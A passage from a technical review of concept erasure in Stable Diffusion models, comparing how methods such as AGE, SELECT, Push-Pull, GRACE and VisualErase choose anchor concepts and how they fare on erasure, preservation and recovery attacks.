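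The two-weight model from the first section suggests why. In that model, the erased concept starts with an output of 0.9, and the neighbour loses 0.8 times whatever the erased concept loses. A distant anchor with an output of 0.4 therefore lowers the neighbour's output by 0.4. A closer anchor at 0.7 lowers it by only 0.16, and a synonym at 0.88 lowers it by 0.016 but leaves the erased concept's output almost unchanged.

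The test may make close anchors look better than they are. The formula that Bui and colleagues start from has a second term that keeps the output for a neutral concept steady, and earlier methods use the anchor as that concept. If the test did the same, choosing the Clumber spaniel as the anchor also directly protected one of the four neighbours that the test counts.

The finding about general terms goes against the common practice of using a parent category as the anchor. Examples range from "cat" for Grumpy Cat in 2023 to the parent categories in *Differential Vector Erasure* in 2026. A parent category is easy to choose and produces a sensible image, so the modest loss may be acceptable when erasing a single concept.

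### AGE's search for an anchor

Nobody wants to pick a good relative by hand for hundreds of erased concepts, so AGE makes the choice part of the training. In the notation of the earlier sections, with θ for the edited weights and θ′ for the original ones, it solves

min over θ of the average over erased concepts c* of
max over anchors c in C of [ ‖ε_θ(c*) − ε_θ′(c)‖² + λ · ‖ε_θ(c) − ε_θ′(c)‖² ]

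C is a list of candidate anchors, and λ is 1 in the experiments. The formula omits the noisy latent and time step, which are the same for every prediction.

The minimisation combines two familiar terms, the alignment objective and a constraint that preserves the anchor's own output. The maximisation is new. Its first term favours anchors whose latent noise differs from that of the erased prompt, which is supposed to rule out synonyms. Its second term favours anchors that the edit has already disturbed, and by locality the most disturbed concepts should be close relatives of the erased one. The same concept thus serves as both anchor and retained concept.

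Trying out every candidate at every step would take too long. AGE instead gives each candidate i a weight π_i and blends their text embeddings in proportions that the Gumbel-Softmax formula supplies:

share of candidate i = exp((log π_i + g_i)/γ) / Σ_j exp((log π_j + g_j)/γ)

Here g_i is random noise and γ is a temperature, set to 0.1. A low temperature makes one or two candidates dominate. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4 and no noise, the shares are 0.6 and 0.4 at a temperature of 1, but 0.983 and 0.017 at 0.1. Because the shares change smoothly with the weights, the training software can compute how to change π to increase the loss. Each update changes π once in that direction, then adjusts the network to lower the loss.

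Mixing the embeddings of two concepts doesn't always produce an image that combines them. When "English springer" was mixed with "church" or "French horn", the image changed gradually, but with "Border collie" it switched abruptly as the collie's share rose from 0.4 to 0.5.

### Does the search find a near concept?

The formula gives little reason to expect a closely related anchor. Suppose the erased concept is "church", and the squared difference between its latent noise and a candidate's is 0.1 for "chapel", 1 for "monastery" and 4 for "golf ball" (invented numbers). Before training, the edited and original networks are identical, so the second term is zero for every candidate and "golf ball" has the highest total. Later, the second term may rise to 0.5 for "monastery" and 0.01 for "golf ball", but "golf ball" still has the higher total, 4.01 to 1.5.

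The first term also reliably rules out synonyms only while the edit is small, because it uses the *edited* network's prediction for the erased prompt. If training has moved the prediction for "church" most of the way to "golf ball", "chapel" is far from that prediction and scores highly.

The nearness comes mostly from a step outside the formula. To save computation, AGE first cuts the list to the 100 candidates whose text embeddings are most similar to the erased concept's. These candidates depend on the vocabulary the developer supplies, and Bui and colleagues compared four vocabularies. In the table, a class counts as gone when it is not among the classifier's top five predictions.

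| Vocabulary | Erased classes gone | Retained classes still recognised |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet class names | 93.5% | 94.4% |
| 3,000 common English words | 87.7% | 85.4% |
| CLIP's tokens | 85.0% | 87.6% |
| 100 similar objects suggested by ChatGPT | 41.8% | 96.5% |
| ESD, for comparison | 88.9% | 56.1% |

ChatGPT's suggestions were too close to the erased concept. For churches, the search selected anchors such as "chapel", "altar room" and "shrine", and churches often remained in the images. Erasure was strongest with ImageNet's class names. With these, the anchors began near the erased concept and drifted toward less related ones during training, as expected from the formula.

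It is also unclear how much the search adds to the shortlist. All 100 weights start equal, and each update changes them by only 0.001 times the gradient. All the erased concepts share the 1,000 updates. Unless the gradients are large, the random noise g_i may largely determine which anchors are chosen, and AGE would then be close to drawing them at random from the shortlist. The drift suggests the search has some effect. Bui and colleagues do not report a run with random draws from the same 100 candidates, which would settle the question.

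### AGE on objects, nudity and styles

The main object test used ten easily recognised ImageNet classes, including churches, parachutes, golf balls and tench (a fish). Each of four runs on Stable Diffusion 1.4 erased five classes at once and checked the effect on the other five. Adversarial preservation is an earlier method from some of the same researchers. The table again uses the five best guesses, except where noted.

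| Method | Erased classes gone | Retained classes recognised | Retained, best guess only | FID on COCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 2.4% | 97.6% | 78.0% | 16.1 |
| ESD | 88.9% | 56.1% | 41.2% | 17.9 |
| UCE | 100% | 49.5% | 23.4% | 19.1 |
| Ablating Concepts | 96.8% | 66.5% | 44.2% | 16.6 |
| MACE | 97.6% | 72.8% | 47.4% | 16.9 |
| Adversarial preservation | 96.1% | 79.9% | 55.2% | 16.3 |
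| AGE | 95.7% | 95.6% | 73.6% | 16.1 |

AGE erases about as much as the other methods and preserves far more. The retained classes have little in common with the erased ones, so the losses in the other rows are further evidence that damage spreads when several concepts are erased at once. Part of AGE's advantage may come from its vocabulary, since the list of ImageNet classes includes the classes used in the test, and the second term directly protects any of them that the search picks.

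AGE is less effective against synonyms. When prompts used another name for an erased class, such as "trash truck", the classifier still ranked that class in its top five guesses for 37.7% of AGE's images, compared with 15.3% for MACE and 0.8% for UCE. Edits that change the output only slightly seem to carry over less well to other wordings. On Stable Diffusion 2.1, AGE still beat ESD, but by a smaller margin, preserving 83.4% of the classes that were meant to be kept, compared with 75.5% for ESD.

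Bui and colleagues also erased all 25 NetFive concepts together and tested whether 75 others were retained. With common English words as its vocabulary, AGE did hardly better than ESD, removing 80.2% and retaining 73.9%, compared with 78.3% and 72.1% for ESD. With ImageNet names, AGE's retention rose to 91.8% but its removal fell to 65.6%. UCE erased both the target concepts and those it should have kept. At this scale, the choice of vocabulary mainly changes AGE's balance between removal and retention.

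For nudity, AGE trained the layers outside cross-attention. A detector found exposed body parts in 1.5% of the pictures AGE generated from the I2P prompts, compared with 1.7% for adversarial preservation, 2.4% for ESD and 9.3% for Ablating Concepts. At a more sensitive detection threshold, adversarial preservation did better than AGE (3.6% against 5.1%). AGE had the best FID, at 14.2. During training, its search passed through anchors such as "model", "drawing" and "toy", which few people would have picked by hand.

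The advantage nearly disappears for artistic styles. After erasing each of five styles, Bui and colleagues measured CLIP scores of 22.4 for the erased style and 30.5 for the retained ones. Adversarial preservation erased more (21.6) and retained slightly less (30.1), while UCE erased less (24.5) and retained more (30.9). These gaps are smaller than the standard deviations across images, which range from 3 to 5.

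### AdvAnchor: an anchor without a name

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *AdvAnchor*. They tested anchors suggested by ChatGPT, including the type closest to the erased concept, its parent class and the type least like it, and found that closer anchors usually preserved more. Putting the same long sentence in front of both the erased concept and the anchor also helped, presumably because it makes the two prompts more alike. The best anchors were descriptions that kept the shared features of a related concept and left out whatever defines the erased one. Results differed noticeably between identical runs, so they averaged three runs for each concept, which matters when the differences between anchors are small.

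Their method builds such an anchor without words. It adds a learned vector to the erased concept's text embedding and adjusts the vector until the two latent noises have a cosine similarity of zero or less. It then trains the network toward this anchor while penalising changes to the unconditional prediction. On average over nine styles, a classifier recognised the erased style in 4.2% of pictures and the retained styles in 94.1%. The corresponding figures were 20.9% and 94.2% for Ablating Concepts, and 2.8% and 87.1% for ESD.

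A drawback of this search is that nobody chooses what the user sees. It favors predictions that differ from the concept's, whether or not they produce a good picture of something else, so a developer would have to check the output for each concept. *AEGIS*, a later method, also replaces the fixed target with an adversarially guided one, mainly to resist prompts that bring the concept back.

### Why some concepts depend more on the anchor

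SELECT uses causal tracing to look for the reason inside the network. It starts with the original model and a copy from which SPEED, the formula-based method from earlier sections, has erased a concept. It then replaces each of 16 cross-attention layers in the original model, one at a time, with the copy's version. The drop in the model's response to the concept's name shows how much that layer contributes to the erasure.

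If p(u) is layer u's share of the total drop, the dispersion is

D = exp(−Σ_u p(u) · log p(u)) / 16

D is 1/16 (0.0625) when only one layer contributes, 0.25 when four layers contribute equally, and 1 when all 16 contribute equally.

The study covers about 100 concepts in each of three categories. For each concept, it tries seven kinds of anchor and averages how much of the original response remains. An anchor counts as a failure if the response drops by less than 0.035.

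| Category | Dispersion | Share of the strongest layer | Response left | Anchors that fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Celebrities | 0.229 | 72.4% | 7.2% | 3.3% |
| Objects | 0.633 | 26.3% | 81.1% | 10.9% |
| Artist styles | 0.658 | 23.9% | 85.7% | 34.7% |

Erasing a celebrity depends on the equivalent of about four layers, while erasing an object or style depends on about ten. *SELECT* concludes that concepts whose effects are spread across more layers are more sensitive to the anchor, but this conclusion has two problems.

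The comparison between categories seems to mix two scales. The reported drops imply an original response of about 0.95 for celebrities and 0.3 for objects and styles. The higher figure matches the rate at which a face detector recognises celebrities in the original model's pictures, and the lower is a typical CLIP similarity. A recognition rate can fall to zero, but CLIP similarity stays well above zero even for an unrelated picture. Much of the gap between 7% and 81% may therefore come from the difference in measures.

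These numbers also average over anchors, which hides how much the results vary between them. A concept that keeps 80% of its response under all seven anchors would count as highly sensitive, even though the choice of anchor makes no difference to it. The study measures something closer to how hard a concept is to erase.

Within a category, where scales are not mixed, dispersion has a correlation of 0.37 to 0.41 with the response that remains after erasure. This modest link accounts for at most about a sixth of the variation, and it has more to do with how hard a concept is to erase than with how sensitive the result is to the choice of anchor.

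### Five types of anchor on ten concepts

A second experiment tests the anchors directly. It erases ten concepts, among them cats, corgis, Pikachu, the Eiffel Tower and knives, and changes nothing but the anchor. For cats, the five types were:

- overlapping with the concept: kitten, house cat
- visually similar: tiger, lynx
- generic: animal, or an empty prompt
- unrelated: chair, airplane
- "sibling exclusive": raccoon, elephant, giraffe, bear, wolf, rabbit

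Sibling exclusive concepts share a parent category with the erased concept but lack its defining attributes. For example, wolves and cats are both animals, but nothing can be both a wolf and a cat. The table shows the average drop in the model's response for the erased concept, for its neighbours and for a broad pool of other concepts.

| Anchor type | Erased concept | Neighbours | Broad pool |
|---|---|---|---|
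| Overlapping | 4.2% | 1.4% | 0.9% |
| Visually similar | 10.1% | 2.0% | 1.3% |
| Generic | 12.9% | 2.6% | 1.5% |
| Sibling exclusive | 15.5% | 2.3% | 1.3% |
| Unrelated | 25.3% | 4.5% | 2.5% |

Sibling anchors erase about a fifth more than generic anchors and do about a tenth less damage to neighbouring concepts. Unrelated anchors erase much more than sibling anchors but do twice as much damage.

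*SELECT* settles the trade-off with a score that multiplies the share of preserved output by the erasure achieved. Erasure beyond a threshold does not raise the score further. Siblings score highest on average, but this ranking depends on the threshold. If we use the averages in the table and count only damage to neighbours, siblings score 0.977 and unrelated anchors 0.955 at a threshold of 15%. At 25%, siblings fall to 0.607 and unrelated anchors stay at 0.955. A developer who cares most about removing the concept could reasonably prefer an unrelated anchor.

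As Bui and colleagues also found, near-synonyms barely erase the concept, and distant anchors do more damage than close ones. But they found unrelated anchors about as bad as an empty prompt, while here unrelated anchors do nearly twice the damage of generic ones. The generic figure averages the empty prompt with a parent category, and the parent category may have lowered it.

### Building an anchor and a retention set

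SELECT turns the finding into a procedure that runs before the erasure method and needs no trial edits.

1. A language model, DeepSeek, lists sibling exclusive concepts for the erased concept.
2. BERT, a model that predicts missing words, tests how strongly each candidate evokes the erased concept's typical associations. For blood, these include "red", "wound" and "stain". BERT fills the gap in sentences such as "A key visual cue of blood is ...", and the candidate's average probability for those words, divided by the erased concept's own, gives a ratio. SELECT keeps the candidates with the lowest ratios.
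3. Each remaining candidate replaces the erased concept in a set of prompts, and a language model measures how natural the new sentences are. The measure is perplexity, which is low for text that the model finds predictable. If the original sentence has a perplexity of 40 and the new one 50, the score is 0.8. If the new one has 100, it is 0.4. The candidate with the highest average becomes the anchor.
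4. The next-best candidates form the retention set, a list of concepts that the erasure method must leave unchanged.

To erase "cat", SELECT used "dog" as the anchor and raccoon, lion, tiger, bear and wolf as the retention set. AGE uses one concept as both the anchor and the concept to retain. Because SELECT separates them, the anchor can be chosen for what the model will generate in place of the erased concept, and the retained concepts for how likely the erasure is to damage them.

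The filter in step 2 addresses a real failure, in which a prompt about red stains and wounds still produces blood after "blood" has been erased. But both tests use only text and don't examine the diffusion model, which may associate a concept with quite different things than BERT does.

*CRCE* (2025) also uses a language model to find nearby concepts to retain. It points out that unrelated concepts are too easy to be useful, since keeping "airplane" intact after erasing "dog" would show little.

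### SELECT with different erasure methods

In the object test, SPEED erased nine concepts, with an empty prompt, the word "ground" or SELECT's choice as the anchor. CLIP then classified the pictures, and the table shows how often it recognised each kind of concept.

| Anchor | Erased object | Its synonyms | Neighbours | Unrelated concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| empty prompt | 45.9% | 49.5% | 91.4% | 94.6% |
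| "ground" | 35.6% | 44.1% | 91.6% | 94.6% |
| SELECT | 0.5% | 7.6% | 92.5% | 97.0% |

The anchor's effect varied widely between objects, which the averages don't show. With "ground" as the anchor, CLIP still recognised the erased object in 92% of pictures for cats and 74.5% for dogs, compared with 0% and 3% with SELECT. The anchor hardly mattered for pigs, which remained in only 1.5% of pictures even with the empty prompt, so testing only pigs would not reveal how much the choice can matter.

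"Ground" is a weak baseline, however. The obvious alternative anchor for a cat is "animal", but the table has no row for a parent category. "Ground" also erases surprisingly poorly, given that unrelated anchors such as "chair" erased the most in the test of five anchor types. Perhaps "ground" behaves more like an empty prompt, because it describes the background of almost any picture.

The runs also differed in their retention sets. When erasing cats, SELECT protected lions and wolves, while the runs with fixed anchors protected pianos and toasters. The table therefore compares combinations of anchor and retention set, not anchors alone. The neighbouring concepts were preserved about equally well in all three rows, so the retention set made little visible difference here. *SELECT* offers only sample images to show that the anchor works without a retention set.

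The larger tests isolate the anchor's effect better, because every run with 100 celebrities or 100 styles used the same list of retained concepts. Each cell below gives the result with a fixed anchor, then the result with SELECT. The fixed anchors were "a person", "art" and "a person wearing clothes".

| Erased concepts | Method | What remains of them | Retained concepts | FID on COCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
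| Celebrities (recognised) | SPEED | 24.2% → 12.7% | 89.3% → 88.7% | 8.4 → 7.7 |
| Celebrities (recognised) | MACE | 2.5% → 1.6% | 79.0% → 76.9% | 9.8 → 7.6 |
| Styles (CLIP score) | SPEED | 26.9 → 25.7 | 28.6 → 27.8 | 13.6 → 15.1 |
| Styles (CLIP score) | MACE | 22.5 → 21.8 | 28.2 → 28.1 | 9.9 → 13.5 |
| Nudity (body parts) | SPEED | 75 → 15 | – | 25.8 → 31.6 |
| Nudity (body parts) | MACE | 80 → 33 | – | 9.2 → 14.3 |

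A better anchor improves erasure in every row, but retained concepts are preserved slightly less well in all four rows that measure them. Everyday images also get worse when the erased concept is a style or nudity. SELECT was also combined with OCE, another formula-based method, but the only evidence that this helps is sample images in which erasing bananas damages other fruits less.

The anchors for nudity were phrases such as "a gardener in overalls and long sleeves", which are far more specific than "a person wearing clothes". The drop from 75 detections to 15 suggests that the wording can matter a lot. It would be useful to know how often harmless prompts now produce a gardener.

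A more serious objection is that a celebrity's sibling concept is another celebrity, and the anchors include Danny DeVito, Lupita Nyong'o and Keanu Reeves. If the purpose is to stop a model from depicting real people without their consent, replacing one real face with another defeats it, so "a person" is the better anchor even though it is slightly weaker.

Erasing many concepts creates another difficulty, because a good sibling for one celebrity may also be on the erasure list, or close to someone who is. The celebrity and style tests therefore could not use SELECT's own retention sets. SELECT does not yet have a method for assigning all the anchors jointly.

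### The 2023 claim, reconsidered

Kumari and colleagues based their claim of robustness to the choice of anchor on tests that erased Grumpy Cat using three feline anchors. One anchor, the British Shorthair, is a sibling of Grumpy Cat, and the other two are broader categories. The later studies also found anchors within this range that work tolerably well. The tests did not include a synonym or an unrelated concept, the kinds of anchor that change the results most. Grumpy Cat may also have been easy to erase, as pigs were for SPEED.

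A narrower version of the claim is still plausible, namely that the exact choice among sensible anchors often makes a modest difference. The evidence against the general claim is strongest for objects in Stable Diffusion 1.4. For styles, an anchor that erases the style better usually preserves other concepts less well.

How much the anchor matters also depends on what the method does with it. *TEA* (2026), which edits the text encoder, uses anchor prompts as examples of safe text and pushes the erased concept's representation across the boundary between safe and unsafe, rather than training the erased prompt to match the anchor. To test the anchor's wording, it deleted the unwanted term without replacing it, so that "naked woman standing at the beach" became "woman standing at the beach". Erasure remained effective with these anchors, although some, such as "a woman taking a bath", are still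 associated with nudity.

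## Applying anchors to attention, images or selected steps: Push-Pull, GRACE and SDErasure

Most of the anchor methods so far train the model, at randomly chosen steps, to predict the same latent noise for the erased concept as for the anchor. Several methods from 2026 instead apply the anchor to the outputs of the key and value matrices, to the decoded picture, or only at the steps where the concept takes shape.

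### Push-Pull: the anchor as a limit

*Push-Pull Attentional Anchoring for Diffusion Concept Erasure* tries to avoid the large weight changes needed to move a concept to a distant anchor. The developer still names the anchor: "person" for celebrities, "dressed person" for nudity, and a nearby category for characters, such as "robot" for R2D2. Training changes only the matrices W_K and W_V in the cross-attention layers and compares their outputs, not the latent noise.

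Let e* be the encoded token of the erased concept, e that of the anchor, and W_orig the original matrix. The two main losses are

L_push = max( cos(W·e*, W_orig·e*) − m_push, 0 )

L_pull = max( m_pull − cos(W·e*, W_orig·e) / cos(W_orig·e*, W_orig·e), 0 )

where cos is the cosine similarity. The push loss stays positive until the concept's new output is different enough from its old one. The pull loss becomes positive when the output has lost too much of its original similarity to the anchor. In the experiments m_pull is 0.4, so the output must keep at least 40% of that similarity. The developer varies m_push to erase more or less.

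Suppose the original matrix maps the concept to (1, 0) and the anchor to (0.6, 0.8), a similarity of 0.6, and m_push is 0.4. A new concept output of (0.4, −0.92) satisfies the push loss, but its similarity to the anchor's output is about −0.5, so it fails the pull loss. An output of (0.4, 0.92) satisfies both. Using the anchor's own output would fail the push loss, because its similarity to the concept's original output is 0.6.

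The anchor therefore only limits how far the push can move the concept, whereas Ablating Concepts trains the concept to match its anchor. The pull loss is zero before training, when its ratio is 1, and stays at zero until the push has removed more than 60% of the concept's similarity to the anchor. This limit is loose. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, celebrities have an average similarity of 0.48 to their anchor, so the pull requires them to keep only about 0.19, which is less than their average similarity of 0.37 to randomly chosen object names.

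The ratio matters because starting similarities vary widely, from 0.13 to 0.88 for celebrities. A fixed threshold would be strict for some concepts and meaningless for others, and it gave a worse trade-off in the paper's test.

Two more loss terms are meant to preserve other output. One, with a weight of 32, keeps the anchor's keys and values pointing in their original directions. The other keeps the unconditional prediction from changing, but only at the noisiest step. I doubt this second term preserves much, because the latent at that step is almost pure noise and the network can predict well by nearly copying its input. Removing both terms clearly hurt preservation, but the paper does not test removing each one alone.

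None of the four terms includes a neighbouring concept. The 50 celebrities and 50 styles used as retained concepts appear only in the evaluation.

Of the methods tested on Stable Diffusion 1.4, Push-Pull achieved the best trade-offs between erasure and preservation for celebrities, styles and characters. But the comparison put some methods at a disadvantage, because those that normally train on a list of retained concepts received only the anchor. For example, this removed much of the protection in MACE.

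The nudity results include two attacks. UnlearnDiff searches for a prompt that brings the concept back, and CCE learns a new token embedding for it. CMMD compares two sets of images, as FID does, but uses CLIP features. Here it measures the change in images generated from COCO captions. STEREO alternates between finding prompts that recover the concept and erasing what they produce. DUO trains on preferences between images.

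| Method | Nudity before attack | After UnlearnDiff | After CCE | CMMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ablating Concepts | 20% | 88% | – | – |
| MACE | 55% | 92% | – | – |
| ESD | 26% | 92% | 69% | 13.94 |
| UCE | 41% | 92% | 79% | 4.05 |
| DUO | 2% | 47% | 1% | 6.44 |
| STEREO | 0% | 8% | 4% | 139.47 |
| Push-Pull | 8% | 83% | 20% | 1.43 |

Push-Pull changes everyday pictures the least and erases well for ordinary prompts, but a prompt search still recovers nudity most of the time. STEREO resists both attacks but severely degrades other images. Since Push-Pull has no adversarial training, a developer could combine its losses with STEREO's search, though the paper does not test this.

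### GRACE: an anchor computed from the prompt

The Push-Pull comparison leaves out methods that rely on detachable modules, because anyone with the files can remove the modules. *GRACE* (Gong, Liang and colleagues, 2026) proposes such a method. It freezes the whole model and trains small adapters in the cross-attention modules. Each adapter has two layers with a nonlinearity between them. The method is new in that nobody has to name the anchor.

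Let e_c be the CLIP text embedding of a training prompt and e_s that of the erased concept, both scaled to length 1. GRACE subtracts the part of the prompt that points toward the concept and rescales the remainder:

e_safe = (e_c − (e_c·e_s)·e_s) / ‖e_c − (e_c·e_s)·e_s‖

For a prompt at (0.8, 0.6) and an erased concept at (1, 0), the dot product is 0.8. Subtracting (0.8, 0) from the prompt leaves (0, 0.6), and rescaling to length 1 gives (0, 1). Gong and colleagues call this vector the safe anchor. Ideally, it represents everything in the prompt except the concept, so erasing Snoopy turns "Snoopy on a beach" into something on a beach.

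During training, the network with its adapters gives the usual estimate of the clean latent. The decoder turns the estimate into a picture, and CLIP's image encoder turns the picture into a vector v. The loss is

L_CLIP = 1 − v·e_safe

This replaces the alignment objective. The frozen network supplies no target noise, so the adapters can learn any noise predictions that produce a suitable picture. Training uses only steps 400 to 800 of 1,000, because noisier latents contain too little of the picture and cleaner ones leave little of it to change.

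### When subtraction fails

The subtraction fails when the prompt contains little besides the concept. If the prompt is just "Snoopy", the remainder is zero, so there is no anchor. A prompt at (0.99, 0.14) is nearly as bad, because rescaling turns its small remainder into (0, 1), so the minor detail represented by the 0.14 becomes the entire target.

Subtraction causes a different problem when the prompt and the erased concept share meaning. Suppose the first coordinate stands for "dog" and the second for what distinguishes Snoopy from other dogs, with Snoopy at (0.8, 0.6). An ordinary dog at (1, 0) has a dot product of 0.8 with Snoopy. Subtracting 0.8 times the Snoopy vector from the dog vector leaves (0.36, −0.48), which rescales to (0.6, −0.8). This new anchor is less like a dog than the original prompt was. Its negative second coordinate also adds the opposite of Snoopy's distinguishing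 features, which was not in the prompt, so the anchor may not match any real picture.

*Erasing Without Collateral Damage* (2026) offers a correction for a related method, CARE, which works on the value vectors in cross-attention without training any weights. Before removing a direction t, CARE reduces the parts of it that retained concepts also use:

d = Σ⁻¹·t,  where Σ = (1/M)·BᵀB + γ·I

The rows of B are the value vectors of M retained concepts (which the paper calls "anchors"), I is the identity matrix and γ is a small constant. With the dog as the only retained concept and γ = 0.1, Snoopy's direction changes from (0.8, 0.6) to about (0.12, 0.99) after rescaling. Subtracting along that direction would leave the dog's vector almost unchanged. But someone has to list the retained concepts again, which the safe anchor was meant to avoid.

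A concept may also span more than one direction. A prompt for a famous painting can evoke Van Gogh even if it isn't close to his name in CLIP's text space. The subtraction then removes only a small part of the prompt, and the safe anchor still describes his painting.

### Keeping the adapters in bounds

GRACE has two safeguards besides the anchor. The first limits the directions in which an adapter can change a layer's features. Gong and colleagues run 500 prompts that mention the concept through the original model and find the directions in which the features vary most, giving more weight to prompts closer to the concept. For Ariana Grande, 6 to 12 of the 640 or 1,280 directions in each layer captured 99% of the variation. A penalty then measures the share of an adapter's change that falls outside the captured directions. If the only captured direction is the first coordinate and the adapter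 adds (3, 4), the penalty is 4/5 = 0.8.

These directions may not be specific to the concept. They describe how the features vary within and between pictures of Ariana Grande, including variation in her surroundings. Gong and colleagues caution that the small number of directions doesn't establish that they are specific to the target.

The second safeguard adjusts each adapter's strength during generation, based on the share of the current features that lies in the sensitive directions. The strength rises steeply around a threshold. With 8 directions out of 1,280, the threshold is 0.109, and a share of 0.05 gives a strength of 9%, while a share of 0.2 gives 97%. A time factor keeps the adapters weak during the first steps, then strengthens them over about six of the 50 steps. Because GRACE sets the strength from the developing image, rather than from the prompt as SPM does, a prompt that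 avoids the concept's name can still activate the adapters.

### GRACE's results

In the main test on Stable Diffusion 1.5, Gong and colleagues erased Snoopy, then Winnie the Pooh and Hello Kitty as well. The CLIP score for Snoopy was 28.32 before erasure. FID measures how much the edited model's pictures of Pikachu, a retained concept, differ from the original model's.

| Method | Snoopy erased: CLIP score, Snoopy | Snoopy erased: FID, Pikachu | All three erased: CLIP score, Snoopy | All three erased: FID, Pikachu |
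|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 25.44 | 26.52 | 20.92 | 45.42 |
| MACE | 23.50 | 91.78 | 19.67 | 120.84 |
| SPEED | 20.90 | 21.43 | 19.34 | 29.67 |
| SPM | 19.38 | 32.37 | 18.25 | 44.32 |
| GRACE | 20.07 | 19.74 | 19.02 | 23.68 |

SPM removes slightly more of Snoopy, but GRACE preserves Pikachu better, especially after three concepts are erased. Differences in test settings may explain some of the Pikachu gap, because Lyu and colleagues measured an FID of 18.6 for Pikachu in their own test of SPM. Both methods also preserved images of dogs, with an FID of 24.5 for GRACE and 26.4 for SPM, so the overlap between "Snoopy" and "dog" did no unusual harm here.

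After GRACE erased 50 celebrities, a detector still recognised 3.3% of them and 83.0% of the retained celebrities. The corresponding figures for MACE were 3.1% and 78.6%. When GRACE was used to erase nudity, the prompt attack Ring-A-Bell recovered none. A stronger attack that searches for embeddings produced nudity in 41.5% of pictures, compared with 92.0% for the original model.

It is hard to tell how much of this is due to the safe anchor, because every version in the ablation keeps it. The ablation drops the penalty or the gate, or replaces the weighted directions with ordinary ones. All versions reduce nudity to 0.0% and differ only in preservation, with an FID on COCO captions of 19.27 for the full method and 28.30 without the penalty. A run with "a person wearing clothes" as the target text would have shown whether subtraction works better than a named anchor. GRACE also replaces one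 manual choice with two others, since Gong and colleagues set the penalty's weight by category and the starting time by concept.

### SDErasure: finding the steps that matter

GRACE trains on the same range of steps for every concept. Miao, Fang and colleagues argue in *SDErasure* (ICLR 2026) that each concept depends on its own small set of critical steps, and that applying one strategy to all concepts causes much of the damage. They use a diffusion classifier to find those steps.

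A diffusion classifier uses an ordinary diffusion model to test whether a picture shows a concept. It adds known noise to the picture and computes the model's noise-prediction error with different prompts. The prompt with the smallest error best describes the picture. The classifier usually averages the errors over many steps, but the errors at individual steps show where the prompt makes a difference. For example, a picture in Van Gogh's style might give errors of 0.80 with his name in the prompt and 0.81 without it at a very noisy step, 0.40 and 0.48 in the middle, and 0.10 for both near the end (invented numbers). Naming Van Gogh helps most in the middle, so training there should change his style with the least interference elsewhere.

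At the critical steps, SDErasure aligns the model's score with the anchor's. Because the score is proportional to the latent noise, this is the usual alignment objective applied to fewer steps. It can replace a concept with a named anchor or erase it without one. SDErasure also adds two preservation losses. One applies to the early steps and guards against the spillover between steps that Li and colleagues suspected in ANT, and the other protects retained concepts.

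Miao and colleagues report reducing FID from 9.51 to 6.74. Stable Diffusion usually scores above 12 against real photographs, so they probably computed FID against the original model's images.

Independent measurements support the idea that timing differs between concepts. In *Not All Steps Matter*, Bandara, Kumari and Cheung (2026) compared prompts with and without each of 36 concepts in Stable Diffusion 1.4, such as "a photo of a nude woman" and "a photo of a woman". They recorded the difference in the cross-attention outputs at each of 30 steps. The difference faded fastest for nudity, violence and similar content, more slowly for objects, and slowest for styles.

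They also derive a schedule for suppressing a concept during generation. If a given strength of suppression does the same harm to other content at every step, the least harmful schedule makes strength proportional to the concept's signal. Suppose the signal is 3 at one step and 1 at another, and total removal (the sum of strength times signal) must reach 2. Measured as the sum of squared strengths, the harm is 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5 with equal strengths of 0.5, and 0.6² + 0.2² = 0.4 with strengths of 0.6 and 0.2.

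This schedule acts most strongly at the beginning, where the signal is largest, whereas ANT and GRACE intervene less then to protect the layout. These approaches conflict because the early steps determine both the concept and the layout. Gong and colleagues found that starting GRACE earlier erased more but also changed neighbouring concepts more. Bandara and colleagues measure the size of the signal, not its effect on the finished picture, so their results can't show which compromise is better.

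### VisualErase: a critique of redirecting text

All these methods start from what a prompt means. *VisualErase* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that redirecting a prompt can leave the network's ability to draw the concept intact. Its evidence is TINA+, a text-free attack that some of the same researchers developed. TINA+ uses inversion to search for starting noise from which the edited network reproduces a picture of the concept.

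They tested erasing Van Gogh's style from Stable Diffusion 1.4. The table shows how often a classifier recognised the style with ordinary prompts, with adversarial prompts from UnlearnDiff, and with TINA+.

| Method | Ordinary prompts | UnlearnDiff | TINA+ | FID on COCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 76% | 96% | 76% | 14.0 |
| ESD | 2% | 32% | 60% | 14.5 |
| Ablating Concepts | 12% | 77% | 72% | 14.0 |
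| MACE | 4% | 56% | 72% | 12.4 |
| SPM | 42% | 88% | 74% | 14.0 |
| STEREO | 0% | 0% | 46% | 15.8 |
| VisualErase | 0% | 0% | 0% | 14.7 |

The attack recovers the style from a model edited with Ablating Concepts almost as often as from the unedited model. It still recovers the style nearly half the time after STEREO, which stops every prompt search in the test.

VisualErase trains on pairs of pictures. For each picture with the concept, an image editor makes a counterpart without it: a realistic version of a Van Gogh, an invented face in place of Taylor Swift's, or clothes on a naked person. The editor keeps the rest of the scene as close to the original as possible. Each counterpart is in effect an anchor for one picture instead of for a whole concept.

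The target noise follows from the formula for the clean estimate. Let z_src be the latent of the original picture, z_ref that of the counterpart and z_t the noisy version of z_src. Setting the clean estimate equal to z_ref and solving for the noise gives

ε_target = (z_t − a_t·z_ref) / √(1 − a_t²)

With a_t = 0.8, z_src = 1 and noise of 0.5, the noisy latent is 1.1. If z_ref is 0.25, the target is (1.1 − 0.2)/0.6 = 1.5. A network that predicts 1.5 will estimate a clean latent of 0.25, so denoising will move toward the counterpart.

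The target differs from the true noise by (z_src − z_ref) times a_t/√(1 − a_t²). That factor rises from 0.1 when a_t is 0.1 to 7 when a_t is 0.99, so an unweighted squared loss requires by far the largest corrections on nearly clean images.

Training pulls both the prompted and the unconditional prediction toward this target. A third term keeps the predictions on noisy counterparts equal to a frozen copy's. All but One protects the unconditional prediction everywhere, whereas VisualErase deliberately changes it, but only for latents that contain the concept. The ablation on Van Gogh shows why:

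| Training terms | TINA+ | FID on COCO |
|---|---|---|
| prompted prediction | 66% | 16.0 |
| unconditional prediction | 2% | 25.3 |
| both | 0% | 22.0 |
| both, with preservation | 0% | 14.7 |

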